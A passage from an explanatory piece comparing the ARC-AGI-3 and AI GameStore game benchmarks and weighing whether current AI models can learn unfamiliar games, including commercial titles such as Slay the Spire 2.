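AI GameStore, a February 2026 test that uses rebuilt versions of 100 popular games, comes closer to those. The two tests give players quite different kinds of help.

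| | ARC-AGI-3 | AI GameStore |
|---|---|---|
| Where the games come from | Invented for the test | Rebuilt from popular games, so a model may know the originals |
| Explanation | None | A description of the game |
| Pace | Waits for each action | Runs in real time but pauses every second for the model |
| What earns points | Finishing levels in few actions | Progress within two minutes of game time |
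| Human comparison | The median of those who finished the level | The median player |

The best score on AI GameStore, 8.5, is probably far out of date, because models of about that generation scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and models have since reached 100% on that test. It is hard to guess how much higher newer models would score on AI GameStore, because a player who is excellent at working out rules can still be too slow to dodge an obstacle, and pausing the game every second doesn't entirely remove that problem.

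Julian Togelius and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI still fails at unfamiliar games. Their standard is that a program should learn a new game within tens of hours. This is much longer than the two minutes AI GameStore allows, and it suits commercial games, which often take that long to finish. The Atari programs that needed weeks or years of play would not meet it.

It is no longer true in general that AI fails at unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of hidden games in fewer actions than most of the people who finished them. The evidence is more mixed for full commercial games. OpenAI lists several successes for GPT-5.6 Sol, including finishing *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen image alone and completing the first stages of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Astra's run through *Portal* would fit within the allowance even in real time. But all these games are years old and have many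 guides online, so a model may know the solutions before it starts.

The best example of an unfamiliar commercial game is *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after Sol's training data ended. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, in which Sol beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges. Sol can't have memorised that challenge, but its training data may well have included the first *Slay the Spire*, and a sequel usually keeps many of the original's rules. The game is also turn-based and prints its rules on the cards, which suits a language model far better than a fast action game.

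These are individual demonstrations, and people tend to publicise the ones that work. Nobody seems to have given a current model a varied set of newly released commercial games, let it play each for tens of hours and compared it with first-time players. Until someone does, Togelius and his colleagues could still be right about fast, three-dimensional games with long stories, even though machines have overtaken people at learning small puzzle games.
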